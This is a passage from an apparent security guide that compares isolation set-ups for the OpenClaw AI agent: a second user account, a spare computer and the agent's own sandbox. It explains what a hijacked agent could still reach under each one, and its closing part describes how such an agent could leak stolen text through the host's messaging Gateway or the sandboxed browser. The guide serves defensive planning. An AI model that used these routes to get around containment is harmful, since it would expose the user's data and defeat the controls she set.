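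|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her usual account, no sandbox | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Within reach |
| A second user account on the laptop | Protected by file permissions | Protected by file permissions | Exposed | Within reach |
| A spare computer | Not there | Not there, unless she logs in on it | Exposed | Within reach, unless she uses a guest network |
| OpenClaw's sandbox for every session, with default settings | Not in the container | Not in the container | Exposed | Out of the shell's reach |

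The mailbox is exposed in every row because she connected it on purpose. As in the travel-booking case, giving the agent a separate mailbox would help more than switching from one isolated set-up to another.

**A second user account** costs nothing and takes a few minutes to set up. It would also work for Claude's computer use, since Claude would see only that account's applications and files, but the user would have to switch accounts to work with the results. The protection depends on the operating system's file permissions, so a kernel flaw would defeat it, and so would giving the second account administrator rights. Until 2021, Ubuntu by default let other accounts on the machine read a new user's home folder. Programs on the laptop that accept connections from the same machine usually accept them from any account, including the second one.

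**A spare computer** doesn't share a kernel or disk with her main one. It also follows most of Microsoft's advice, if she creates new accounts for it. If she signs in to her usual browser profile there, syncing may copy her saved passwords onto it. DefectDojo's *Using OpenClaw Without Getting Hacked* recommends a VM or an isolated Mac mini on a guest network, which would keep a hijacked agent away from her other devices, and describes a Docker container alone as too weak. She would have to keep the second machine updated, and an attacker could easily go unnoticed on an always-on computer that nobody checks.

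**OpenClaw's own sandbox** has the strictest default settings of the three, but users are likely to loosen them. The standard container lacks Node, which many skills need to run, and it has no network access, so it can't download packages. To install this software from inside the container, a designer has to open the network, make the system files writable and run the container as its administrator. An attacker who later hijacks the agent gets the same permissions. She could avoid this by building a container image with the software already installed, but she may not know how.

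Closing the container's network doesn't stop the agent from sending messages either, because the Gateway sends them from the host. A hijacked agent could probably still put stolen text into an email or a chat. The optional sandboxed browser has its own network connection, so the agent might also be able to send stolen text through it. Both points are inferences from OpenClaw's documentation. She can deny the agent the messaging and browser tools, but then it could only sort enquiries, and she installed it to reply to them too.
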